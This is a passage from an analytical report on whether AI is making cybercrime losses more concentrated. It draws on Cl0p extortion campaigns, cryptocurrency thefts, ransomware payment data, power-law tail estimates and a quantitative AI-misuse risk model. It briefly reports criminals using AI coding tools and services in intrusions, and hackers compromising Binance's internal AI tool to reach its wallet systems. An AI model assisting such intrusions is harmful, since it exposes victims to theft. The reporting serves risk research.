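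But even then, copying one attack to many sites did not require AI. Security Affairs reports that the security firm Rapid7 found a hidden access program with the same name at several victims, a possible sign that Cl0p had automated the break-ins. AI would probably help more with finding the flaw. The flaw Cl0p used in 2021 against Accellion, another file-transfer product, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If AI made such flaws much cheaper, common-cause events would become more frequent, though not necessarily larger. Among the attacks it examined, the NCSC's warning of November 2026 found no AI-driven attack that used a new weakness.

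Reaching more victims also doesn't guarantee more money. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid in successive Cl0p campaigns. Coveware helps organisations respond to extortion, and its figures draw on its own cases.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% |
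| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded |

In 2025 Cl0p stole sensitive data through Oracle's business software, and most victims could not work out what the gang had taken. Coveware considers these ideal conditions for extortion, yet few victims replied. Companies have learned that paying doesn't remove their duty to report a breach, and that criminals often keep the data anyway. AI could help a gang tailor its threats, but it can't make the gang's promise to delete the data more believable.

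Coveware expects some gangs to return to locking files, because victims pay more readily when they can't work. If a gang locked files through a shared flaw, each victim would lose much more than from a data theft, so the total harm would be greater even if the gang hit no more organisations.

AI could also create new shared suppliers. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* cites a World Economic Forum finding that 65% of large companies consider weaknesses at suppliers their greatest cyber challenge, up from 54% a year earlier. The insurer Allianz (2026) also reports growing reliance on outside providers for critical data and services. Both findings concern suppliers in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI companies. CrowdStrike is a better guide to the danger, because its software ran on a small share of the world's computers but on many important ones. If thousands of companies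 gave agents from one AI provider access to their email and payment systems, a break-in at that provider could expose them all at once.

Attacks tailored to each victim have the opposite effect. The attackers who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices relied on weak passwords. No single discovery let them into every device, and no single repair would have stopped them, because the owners had to change the passwords one by one. If AI finds a different way into each company, total losses can rise while the worst years become less extreme.

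For instance, AI might raise the yearly chance of a loss at each of the 1,000 companies from 1% to 3%, while lowering the correlation between them from 0.1 to 0.01. The average number of victims would triple from 10 to 30, but the standard deviation would fall from 32 to 18. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how AI has changed the correlation. The correlation might fall less if thousands of agents run on the same model and look for the same mistakes.

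Faster patching would also reduce correlated losses, if organisations install the patches. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploits in newer versions of Windows before the tool leaked in April 2017. In May, the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour. Steinberg and colleagues report that millions of systems still lacked the necessary updates after WannaCry, and NotPetya struck in June. AI that tests and installs fixes quickly could close many of these gaps.

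Quick updates carry their own risk, however. NotPetya got into companies through an update, and CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers before anyone could stop it. A company that waits a day before installing updates may avoid a bad one, but it leaves known flaws open for another day. Suppliers can reduce both risks by sending each update to a small group of customers first and to everyone else a few hours later.

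## What crime records show so far

If AI is shifting harm towards a few very large attacks, the largest attacks should account for a growing share of losses, and that growth should begin after criminals gained access to capable AI. The timing is a useful test because AI agents are so recent. The criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations did so in 2025, and no model completed AISI's 32-step network attack until April 2026. AI agents therefore can't have started a trend that was already under way in 2022.

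The most detailed records cover cryptocurrency theft and ransomware. Both leave traces on blockchains, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency payments, so analysts can measure them even when victims don't report them. These records leave out most ordinary fraud against individuals. They also come mainly from companies that sell security or tracing services, each of which sees only some of the crimes.

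### Cryptocurrency theft

Chainalysis, an American company that traces payments on blockchains, found that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency between January and early December 2025. It valued the coins at their price when they were stolen. The largest theft was in February, when hackers took $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai.

The three largest thefts made up 69% of losses from exchanges and other businesses that handle coins for customers. Bybit's loss was more than 1,000 times the median theft, a ratio not reached in any earlier year. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports that three thefts accounted for over two thirds of all stolen funds, but the 69% excludes thefts from people's own wallets. With those included, the share falls to about 55%.

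Both measures depend heavily on the Bybit theft. Without it, services would have lost about $1.2 billion in 2025, down from about $1.9 billion in 2024. The largest remaining theft would have been at most about 240 times the median.

Thefts from personal wallets nearly tripled over the same period, from 54,000 in 2022 to 158,000 in 2025, according to Chainalysis, which considers even the 2025 count a low estimate. Victims lost $713 million in 2025, or about $4,500 per theft. That total was less than half of the $1.5 billion stolen from personal wallets in 2024.

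Small thefts made up 7% of all stolen value in 2022, 44% in 2024 and 21% in 2025. Their share tripled from 2022 to 2025 but fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025, so any apparent shift towards large thefts depends on the starting year.

Thieves stole $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, according to OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023). The largest theft that year took $625 million from Ronin, a service for moving coins between blockchains.

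| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal wallets | $0.3 billion (7%) | $0.7 billion (21%) |
| Services, except the largest theft | $2.9 billion (76%) | $1.2 billion (35%) |
| Largest theft | $0.6 billion (16%) | $1.5 billion (44%) |
| Total | $3.8 billion | $3.4 billion |

The smallest thefts and the largest one both gained share from those in between. AI would produce this pattern if it made small victims profitable and put the largest ones within reach, but a fall in thefts from decentralised finance is a simpler explanation. Decentralised finance, a group of services that run on automatic contracts instead of through a company, accounted for 82% of the money stolen in 2022. The value held in these services recovered in 2024 and 2025, but thefts from them stayed low, which Chainalysis thinks may reflect better security.

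Better monitoring and faster responses remove medium-sized thefts from the record, so the largest theft's share of total losses rises even if that theft is no bigger than before. In September 2025, for example, thieves tricked a user of Venus Protocol into handing over control of a $13 million account. A monitoring system that Venus had installed a month earlier raised an alarm, and Venus paused its service within 20 minutes. It recovered all the money within 12 hours and froze $3 million of the attackers' own assets.

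Rising coin prices are a weaker explanation. If every coin doubled in value, the value of every theft would double too, and the largest would keep the same share of the total. Prices matter more for yearly totals, but the totals don't follow prices closely. The 2022 total was a record at the time, even though the market fell sharply that year. The growing number of people who own cryptocurrency probably explains much of the rise in wallet thefts.

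### North Korea's fewer, larger thefts

Chainalysis attributes at least $2.02 billion of the 2025 thefts to North Korean hackers, 51% more than in 2024, although it knows of 74% fewer attacks by them. The average known attack therefore brought in nearly six times as much as in 2024. Most of that increase came from the Bybit theft. Without it, the hackers' total would have fallen from about $1.34 billion to $520 million, and the average per attack would have risen by only about 50%.

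The preference for large targets is older than capable AI. North Korean hackers also carried out the Ronin theft, and in every year from 2022 to 2025 they took larger sums than other thieves. They rely on a lot of human work. Some get hired as remote IT staff at cryptocurrency companies, while others pose as recruiters and give candidates "technical tests" that steal their passwords. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis told The Record, in *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*, that social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, was still the hackers' main method.

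The hackers may also have made fewer attacks because they were busy laundering the money from Bybit. Laundering typically takes them about 45 days, and they move more than 60% of the money in transfers of less than $500,000. Moving $1.5 billion in transfers of that size would take at least 3,000 of them. A group that has to stop stealing while it launders can carry out only a few thefts a year, so it gains more by making each one large. North Korea's hackers are like the gang with only ten cash-outs a year, except that they can also launder very large sums.

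The number of attacks may have fallen less than the records show. Chainalysis acknowledges it may be seeing only the most visible part of North Korea's activity. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes a "massive long tail of smaller thefts" that together rival the largest ones in value. If analysts are better at linking large thefts to North Korea than small ones, its attacks will appear fewer, and larger on average, than they are.

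### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the Bybit theft and almost twice what thieves took from the whole industry in 2025. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies responsibility.

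According to Binance's own investigation, described by Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, the attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned enough about the engineer and other developers to continue. They held fake job interviews, broke into more employees' devices and compromised one of Binance's internal AI tools. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that they used this tool to reach the systems that control Binance's wallets, and that the withdrawals lasted nearly four hours.

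Explanations of the theft differ in how much they blame AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their code. Greig reports that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said no single mistake or breach was responsible. The internal AI tool belonged to Binance, not the hackers.

If the hackers used no AI of their own, the theft is not evidence that AI made attackers more capable, but AI still contributed to a very large loss. A company that connects an AI tool to its most valuable systems gives intruders another way in, and the companies with the most to lose may be among the first to do so. Large losses could therefore become more common even if attackers never used AI.

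Radar Digital reports that $2.85 billion of the stolen money, about 45%, was blocked. That would leave the hackers with at most $3.5 billion, still more than all the cryptocurrency thefts of 2025 combined. As in the earlier example of the $500 million theft, seizures would have to take nearly everything to make such a crime less profitable than a small one. The FBI urged exchanges to block the remaining money, which the hackers were moving through thousands of apparently automated transactions.

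The Binance theft will make losses in 2026 very concentrated. Even if the other thefts that year total as much as all thefts in 2025, it will account for about 65% of the amount stolen. This does not prove that the underlying distribution has changed. If theft sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, about a quarter of new records will be at least 4.2 times the previous one. Two giant thefts in two years suggest that the tail may have become heavier, but establishing whether it has requires a statistical test.

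### Ransom payments

Ransomware records show a different pattern. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* reports that gangs received about $820 million in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024, but that the number of victims they claimed on their websites rose by 50%.

The fall in ransomware payments may not be real. Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after a year has ended. Its first estimate for 2025 is about 1% higher than its first estimate for 2024, which was only $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to eventually approach or exceed $900 million. Both years are well below the $1.1 billion reported for 2023 in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

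The median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, while the total paid barely changed. Together, these figures imply a shift away from large victims, although the rise in the median alone looks like a shift towards them. For the mean to rise by the same proportion as the median, the number of payments would have had to fall by about 80%.

The number of payments probably fell by much less. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimates that 63.8% of victims paid in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. If the number of victims rose by 50%, the number who paid fell by about a third and the mean payment rose by about 36%. The median rose by 368%, so typical payments moved closer in size to the largest ones and ransom income became less concentrated. This may be because many victims who would once have paid a few thousand dollars now pay nothing.

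Corsin Camichel founded eCrime.ch, which tracks the victims that gangs claim. He told Chainalysis that gangs were attempting fewer big intrusions and attacking more small and medium-sized companies because they assumed these would pay faster.

All these figures measure what criminals gain, which can be far less than what victims lose. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year. So losses could become more concentrated even if payments become more spread out.

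For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack. Median demands and payments both fell, but the average cost of recovery, excluding any ransom, rose by 11% to $1.7 million. That average could have risen whether or not losses became more concentrated.

### How three payments can change the average

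Each quarter, Coveware, owned by the software company Veeam, publishes the mean and median ransom paid in the cases it handles. The ratio of the mean to the median is a rough measure of how much the largest payments dominate.

| Quarter | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean divided by median | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | about $1,100,000 | about $400,000 | 2.8 | 26% |
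| Q3 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Q4 2025 | $592,000 | $325,000 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Q1 2026 | $680,000 | $301,000 | 2.3 | 23% |
| Q2 2026 | $1,881,000 | $150,000 | 12.5 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,000 | $400,000 | 2.6 | just over 20% |

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* attributes an apparent sharp shift towards large attacks in the second quarter of 2026 to a handful of very high payments, many from law firms. A group called Silent Ransom phoned the firms' staff and pretended to be IT support. In some cases its members walked into the offices and copied files from the computers. The group then threatened to publish the firms' confidential records.

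Very few payments could produce such a jump. Coveware's percentages for victims' industries and sizes that quarter are all consistent with a total of 99 cases. If 19% of those victims paid, there were about 19 payments. Suppose 16 of them were ordinary, with a mean of $345,000, which is 2.3 times the quarter's median. The other three would have to average about $10 million to raise the overall mean to $1.88 million. That is plausible for this group, which had demanded $13 million from the law firm Jones Day a few months earlier, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026).

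Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) shows that the ratio was back at 2.6 in the next quarter. If payments followed a power law, the tail exponent would have gone from about 1.35 to 1.04 and back up to 1.29 within six months. Much more likely, the exponent hardly changed and a few large payments happened to fall in one quarter.

Coveware's comments on these figures don't always match the ratios. It described a "pronounced gap" in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the ratio between mean and median was the lowest of the six. In the third quarter of 2026 it took a narrowing gap as a sign that the market was splitting in two, although Veeam's report on the first quarter had drawn a similar conclusion from a widening one.

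Figures from other firms are just as sensitive to single payments. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the average payment by clients of the security company GuidePoint rose 34% in a year, to $321,000. Only about six clients paid in the latest quarter, so a single payment $486,000 higher could account for the whole increase.

The median size of victims in Coveware's cases increased from 200 employees in late 2025 to 500 in the first quarter of 2026 and 750 in the second. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that organisations with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19% of cases between the first and second quarters. With around 100 cases a quarter, that difference is about five victims and could easily be chance. Coveware also finds that a company's size is a poor predictor of the ransom it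 pays. Victims pay the most when they have lost critical systems and have no working backups.

### Why fewer victims pay

The clearest trend in the ransomware records is that a shrinking share of victims pay, and it began long before criminals had capable AI. The share fell from 77% in 2019 to 41% in 2022 and 24% in 2025, according to Coveware's yearly averages in an earlier edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*. Veeam attributes this mainly to better backups and to victims' growing distrust of promises to delete stolen data. When police seized the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found that the gang had not intentionally deleted any victim's data since 2022.

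When some victims refuse to pay, ransom income can become more or less concentrated even if the attacks stay the same. If ten small victims pay $50,000 each and two large ones pay $1 million each, the large victims provide 80% of the income. That share rises to 89% if half of the small victims stop paying, or falls to 67% if one of the large victims stops instead.

Both large and medium-sized victims have refused to pay ransoms. The mean ransom payment in Coveware's data fell by 66% in the third quarter of 2025, which *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (Coveware, 2025) attributes partly to large companies refusing to pay. In early 2026 the mean rose while the median fell. Veeam attributed this to more medium-sized victims recovering on their own or rejecting demands.

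Coveware expected lower profits to push gangs towards large companies, because gangs that can no longer make enough from easy victims will spend more on each attack and need a larger ransom to cover the cost. It gave the example of a gang that offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access to the broadcaster's network. Gangs might therefore move to larger targets even if AI doesn't make those targets easier to attack. But Coveware also found that gangs that pick large targets are paid less often, and that the Akira gang did well by attacking as many companies as it could, of any size.

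Police action has also changed the market. When police break up a gang, its members usually join another one, and the surviving gangs grow. *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that four gangs claimed 41% of all victims in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter the market had broken up again. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest gangs together accounted for less than half of the activity Check Point observed. These figures don't measure how concentrated losses are, since one small gang can cause an enormous loss.

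If AI lets one person do the work of a gang, attackers working alone or in very small groups should become more common. Their share of Coveware's cases rose from 6% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12%, 13% and then 17% in the second quarter of 2026, before dropping to 6%. There are too few cases for either the rise or the fall to be strong evidence.

### More victims and cheaper access

The number of victims that ransomware gangs claim is still growing. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Check Point counted 2,830 claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026 and GuidePoint counted 2,760, both records.

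Most of these claims are unconfirmed. Comparitech recorded 1,926 attacks on businesses in the first quarter of 2026, but only 121 had been confirmed. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had relisted old victims or copied victims from other gangs' sites, which makes attacks look more numerous.

Gangs also use these lists to pressure victims who haven't paid, so the lists can grow just because more victims refuse to pay. If gangs listed only those who refused, the fall in Coveware's payment rate from 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 would make the lists about 9% longer with no increase in attacks. Claimed victims rose 50% in 2025, so much of the increase probably reflects more attacks.

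The falling price of access to victims' networks is a more direct sign that attacks are becoming cheaper. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to ransomware gangs. The security firm Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a large supply of passwords stolen by malware. Access that gives control over a large company's whole network still sells for more.

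These prices fit the prediction that cheaper attacks mainly bring in smaller victims. Ordinary access has become abundant, while access to the most valuable networks is still scarce and expensive. But prices began falling before AI agents could break into networks, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from that of stolen passwords. Darkweb IQ also counted nearly the same number of offers in January 2026 (675) as a year earlier (646).

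The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September 2026. Coveware's and Check Point's latest figures end that month, so they include at most the first few weeks of the rise. Chainalysis's yearly ransomware totals end in 2025, before any model had completed AISI's 32-step attack. These figures are too early to show whether AI agents have begun to change the sizes of ransomware attacks.

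## Estimating extreme losses when attackers are changing

Two giant cryptocurrency thefts in two years may mean that very large attacks have become more likely, or they may be due to chance. An analyst can try to find out by fitting separate power laws to losses from earlier and later years and checking whether the tail exponent a has fallen. A fit also estimates how often losses larger than any on record will happen, but that estimate is reliable only if future attacks resemble past ones.

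### How to fit a tail

A power law usually holds only above some size, so the analyst chooses a threshold u and ignores every smaller event. The next step is maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the exponent that would make the observed losses most probable. For a power law this has a simple answer. If n losses, x₁ to xₙ, are above the threshold, then

a = n / (ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u))

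where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the threshold is $100,000 and five losses exceed it: $120,000, $150,000, $250,000, $700,000 and $5 million. The logarithms add up to 7.36, so a is 5/7.36, or 0.68. If the largest loss had been $50 million, a would be 0.52.

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about a/√n. Here it is 0.30, so five losses are too few to tell whether a is above or below 1, and therefore whether the mean loss is finite.

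A low threshold includes ordinary events that don't follow the power law, while a high one leaves few events to analyze. Maillart and Sornette set theirs at 70,000 stolen records. Below that size, a more flexible curve called a stretched exponential fitted their data better than a power law, but above it the extra flexibility didn't improve the fit. They estimated a at 0.7, give or take 0.1.

A good fit doesn't prove that losses follow a power law, because other distributions may fit equally well. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) compared three distributions on 167 hacks of American organisations since 2014 that each exposed more than 25,000 records. It scored them by log-likelihood, which is higher (less negative) when a distribution makes the data more probable. A plain power law scored −341, a lognormal −340, and a power law capped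 at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack, −338. The plain power law fit significantly worse than the capped one, but the capped power law and the lognormal fit too similarly to tell which was better.

These distributions give very different forecasts for events larger than any in the data. The plain power law had an exponent of 0.35, which implies that one in 91 such hacks would expose more than 10 billion records. The capped version makes that impossible, and the lognormal makes it rarer.

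### What the fits found

Wheatley and his co-authors started with 1,713 American data breaches of more than 10,000 records between January 2005 and September 2017. For hacks by outsiders, they estimated *a* from 50 events at a time. The estimate fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Accidental leaks, insider thefts and lost hardware showed no such trend.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued in 2016 that data breaches were not becoming heavier-tailed. Wheatley and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, but it may come partly from the mix of events in the data. Pooling hacks with lost laptops and accidental leaks can hide a trend that exists only in hacks.

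Two other groups measured losses in money. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a database of computer incidents that the company Advisen compiles from news media, regulators and other sources. Most of the paper's estimates of the exponent a were below 0.5, whatever the type of incident or the victim's industry. Without a cap, losses with an exponent that low have an infinite mean.

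*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) studied complaints to the French gendarmerie, which polices the countryside and smaller towns. It found that the losses had a finite mean, so a must be above 1. The losses varied so much that their variance could be infinite, which would put a at 2 or below.

A rough check on the French data gives a similar answer. About 1,100 losses were above €40,000, and the largest was €8.07 million, about 200 times that threshold. Under a power law with exponent a, the largest of N losses above a threshold is typically about N^(1/a) times the threshold, which implies that a is about 1.3 here. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single loss.

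| | Unit of loss | Period | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | personal records | 2000–2008 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, hacks only | personal records | 2005–2017 | from 0.6–0.7 down to 0.3–0.4 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | dollars | 2008–2020 | mostly below 0.5 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | euros | 2015–2019 | above 1 |

### Why the exponents differ

The exponent for money differs from the exponent for records because a breach of ten times as many records usually costs less than ten times as much. If cost grows as the number of records raised to the power k, the exponent for money is the exponent for records divided by k. Wheatley and his co-authors cite two estimates of k. Jacobs estimated 0.76 for breaches of up to 100,000 records, and Romanosky, whose data included much larger breaches, estimated 0.3.

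If the exponent for records is 0.35, the exponent for money would be 0.46 on Jacobs's estimate and 1.17 on Romanosky's. The same data on stolen records would therefore imply an infinite mean financial loss on Jacobs's estimate, unless losses are capped, and a finite one on Romanosky's.

The French and American databases also cover different victims. Dacorogna and his co-authors suspect that most of the French complaints came from individuals, and 87.5% of the French complaints with a loss of at least €500 concerned fraud. Most individuals can't lose millions, so losses that large should be rarer among them than among companies.

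The Advisen database lists 132,126 events, but only 3,792 had both a known loss and the victim details the researchers needed. More than a third of those were cases of unauthorised contact or disclosure, such as using someone's personal information to contact them without permission, and many such cases are not criminal attacks.

If large losses are more likely than small ones to become public, the fitted exponent will be too low. For example, if a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to have a published figure, the exponent comes out 0.3 too low, so a true value of 0.8 would look like 0.5. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in the Advisen data, but it could be large, because only 3% of events have loss figures.

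The estimate also depends on the threshold, and Malavasi and his co-authors report estimates at different thresholds. A low threshold can lower the estimate, because ordinary losses often cover a wider range of sizes than a power law fitted to the tail would predict.

Typing errors can create false extremes. When Dacorogna and his co-authors checked the 1,100 largest French losses by hand, the most common error was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. They corrected these errors before fitting the tail. An analyst who works only from totals could not notice them.

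Each of these exponents applies to one unit of loss and one group of victims, so none of them describes computer crime as a whole. Comparing them between years is meaningful only if the unit, the victims and the reporting rules have stayed much the same.

### More attacks or a heavier tail

Very large losses can become more common because there are more attacks, because the exponent has fallen, or for both reasons. The table starts from 1,000 events above the threshold each year and an exponent of 0.74, which Henderson and colleagues found for events with many victims. It compares the typical largest event of the year in four cases.

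| Events per year above the threshold | Exponent a | Typical largest event, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 22 times as large |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 4.3 times as large |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 157 times as large |

If the number of attacks rises tenfold and the mix of sizes stays the same, the typical largest attack becomes 22 times as large. A fall in the exponent from 0.74 to 0.64 has about the same effect as tripling the number of attacks. These figures assume that the largest attack stays below any cap.

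Growth in small attacks can therefore lead to larger ones too, provided each extra attack is as likely to become very large as earlier ones were. An AI agent that breaks into any company with an exposed password might meet this condition, since some of those companies will be very valuable. Software that tricks individuals into sending $500 would not, because each theft would still be $500 however many people it tricked.

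Total losses can be misleading in a similar way, because they can accelerate even when crime isn't getting worse. Maillart and Sornette point out that with an exponent of 0.7, the running total typically grows as time to the power of about 1.4, even if attacks happen at a constant rate. Twenty years of records would typically contain about 2.7 times the loss of ten years, because a longer record is more likely to include a giant event.

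Comparing growth rates at different sizes is more informative. If only the number of attacks changes, the counts of large and small attacks grow at the same rate. In the American data, the number of hacks that exposed more than 10,000 records grew by 8% a year, while the number that exposed more than a million grew by 19%. From 2005 to 2017, that gap of 11 percentage points a year implies that the exponent fell by about 0.3, which matches the fall that Wheatley and his co-authors found by fitting a distribution to the sizes directly.

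The tail of hacks therefore became heavier, at least when measured by the number of records breached. But this happened before criminals had capable AI, and attackers may not have caused it. Wheatley and his co-authors note that the largest possible breach depends on how much data the largest victim holds, and big web companies had come to hold far more records than other organisations. Among breaches of more than 10,000 records, the median size was 6 million records at these companies and 60,000 at other non-financial businesses.

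A fall in the exponent after 2026 could have a similar cause if more companies connect AI tools to their most valuable systems, as Binance did. The exponent alone can't separate that effect from AI's effect on attackers.

### How many events it takes to see a change

Suppose the exponent really falls from 0.74 to 0.64. An analyst compares the same number of tail events before and after the change, and wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of events needed in each period is

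n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.74² + 0.64²) / (0.74 − 0.64)²

which is about 750. The first bracket comes from the chosen risks of a false alarm and of a missed change. The second comes from the standard errors of the two estimates.

| Exponent falls from 0.74 to | Tail events needed in each period | Share of tail events over 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 3,200 | 1.4 times as high |
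| 0.64 | 750 | 2 times as high |
| 0.54 | 160 | 4 times as high |
| 0.44 | 65 | 8 times as high |

A fall to 0.64 doubles the share of events more than 1,000 times the size of the threshold, which matters to anyone preparing for extreme losses. But counting those events directly hardly helps detect the change. Among 750 tail events, about 5 would be that large before the change and 9 after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

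The American data contain 167 hacks above 25,000 records in less than four years, or about 45 a year. At that rate, collecting 750 events would take 17 years. No AI model completed AISI's 32-step network attack until April 2026, so by the end of 2026 an analyst would have only about 30 events from the period since then. The standard error of the estimated exponent would be about 0.13, so the analyst would probably detect only a fall of roughly 0.3 or more.

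Worldwide data or a lower threshold would provide more events, but countries report breaches differently, and smaller events may not follow the same power law.

A rise in the number of attacks is easier to detect, but it is still hard because attacks come in clusters. By 2017 Wheatley and his co-authors expected about 38 hacks of more than 10,000 records every six months. If hacks happened independently, the standard deviation would be about 6. Their data implied a variance 3.5 times as large, which gives a standard deviation of about 11.5. A half-year with 57 hacks, 50% more than expected, would then be only 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

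Late reporting also makes recent counts too low. Of the business breaches added to one American database in the second half of 2012, half had happened within the previous 49 days, but a tenth were more than 570 days old. Wheatley and his co-authors found only about 80% of the usual number of breaches of all kinds in the last two years of their data, and they attribute the shortfall to late reporting. An increase in attacks that began in September 2026 might not fully appear in the data until 2028.

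Forecasts from a very heavy tail are also hard to prove wrong. In spring 2018, Wheatley and his co-authors predicted how many records hackers would expose in the United States in the second half of that year. Their median forecast was 0.5 billion, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They later reported that the total was about 4.5 billion and called it close to the median, although it is nine times as large. One of the figures may be a misprint. But even 4.5 billion was within the range they considered reasonably likely, so either that total or one near the median would be weak evidence about whether the model was right.

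### Building a forecast from its parts

Instead of waiting for enough disasters, researchers can estimate separately the things that produce them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies the risks of AI. Their basic equation is

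yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of their examples is ransomware against small firms. Without AI, they assume 10 groups of about 10 people, with each group making 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every step, from getting in (a 60% chance) to locking the files (80%), and about 6.4% of attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. This gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of harm a year.

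This method lets researchers revise one part of the estimate without waiting for total harm to change. If a new AI model doubles an attacker's chance of getting in, they can work out the effect on harm before any criminal has used the model. They can also see which assumption they disagree about.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and his co-authors used two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to imagine that criminals had an AI model that could solve a certain exercise and all easier ones. The experts estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how successfully, and how much damage they would cause.

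The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. This took so much work that they covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario, which required 50 estimates from each expert.

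For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five specialists. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

### More attempts, but few signs of larger targets

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increases the number of attacks in most scenarios. They estimated the largest increases for phishing by amateurs and data theft by very small groups. This is consistent with the argument that AI helps most where labour and skill were scarce.

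The language model's estimates for ransomware against small firms were published in detail. In the table, "best AI" means the best models of October 2025, and "stronger AI" means a model that can solve all the exercises.

| | Without AI | Best AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, most likely value | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Groups, 90% range | – | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per group, most likely value | 200 | 215 | 250 |
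| Attempts per group, 90% range | – | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year without AI, about 2,600 with the best AI of 2025 and 4,400 with stronger AI. These totals are rough, because multiplying the most likely values of lopsided estimates doesn't necessarily give the most likely total. If attacks in general became 2.2 times as frequent, with the same chance of success and an exponent of 0.74, the typical largest loss would be about 2.9 times as big.

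The human experts disagreed about what limits the number of attackers. Some thought AI would give new groups the technical skill to enter. Others replied that skill was not the main barrier, because newcomers also need a reputation and contacts. The LockBit gang, for instance, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts also doubted that gangs would attack as often as AI allowed, since attacking more often raises the risk of getting caught.

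A comparison of ransomware attacks on small and large companies by groups of similar ability showed no clear sign that AI moves criminals to larger victims. AI increased the number of groups that attacked small companies but hardly changed the number that attacked large ones. Successful attacks also rose much more among small companies.

The results for sabotage of electricity networks were mixed. AI increased the number of attackers more for large networks than for small ones, especially at the higher level of ability. But the number of successful attacks rose less for large networks. These attackers are state institutions that want to cause disruption, so the result is weak evidence about crime for profit.

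### How far to trust the estimates

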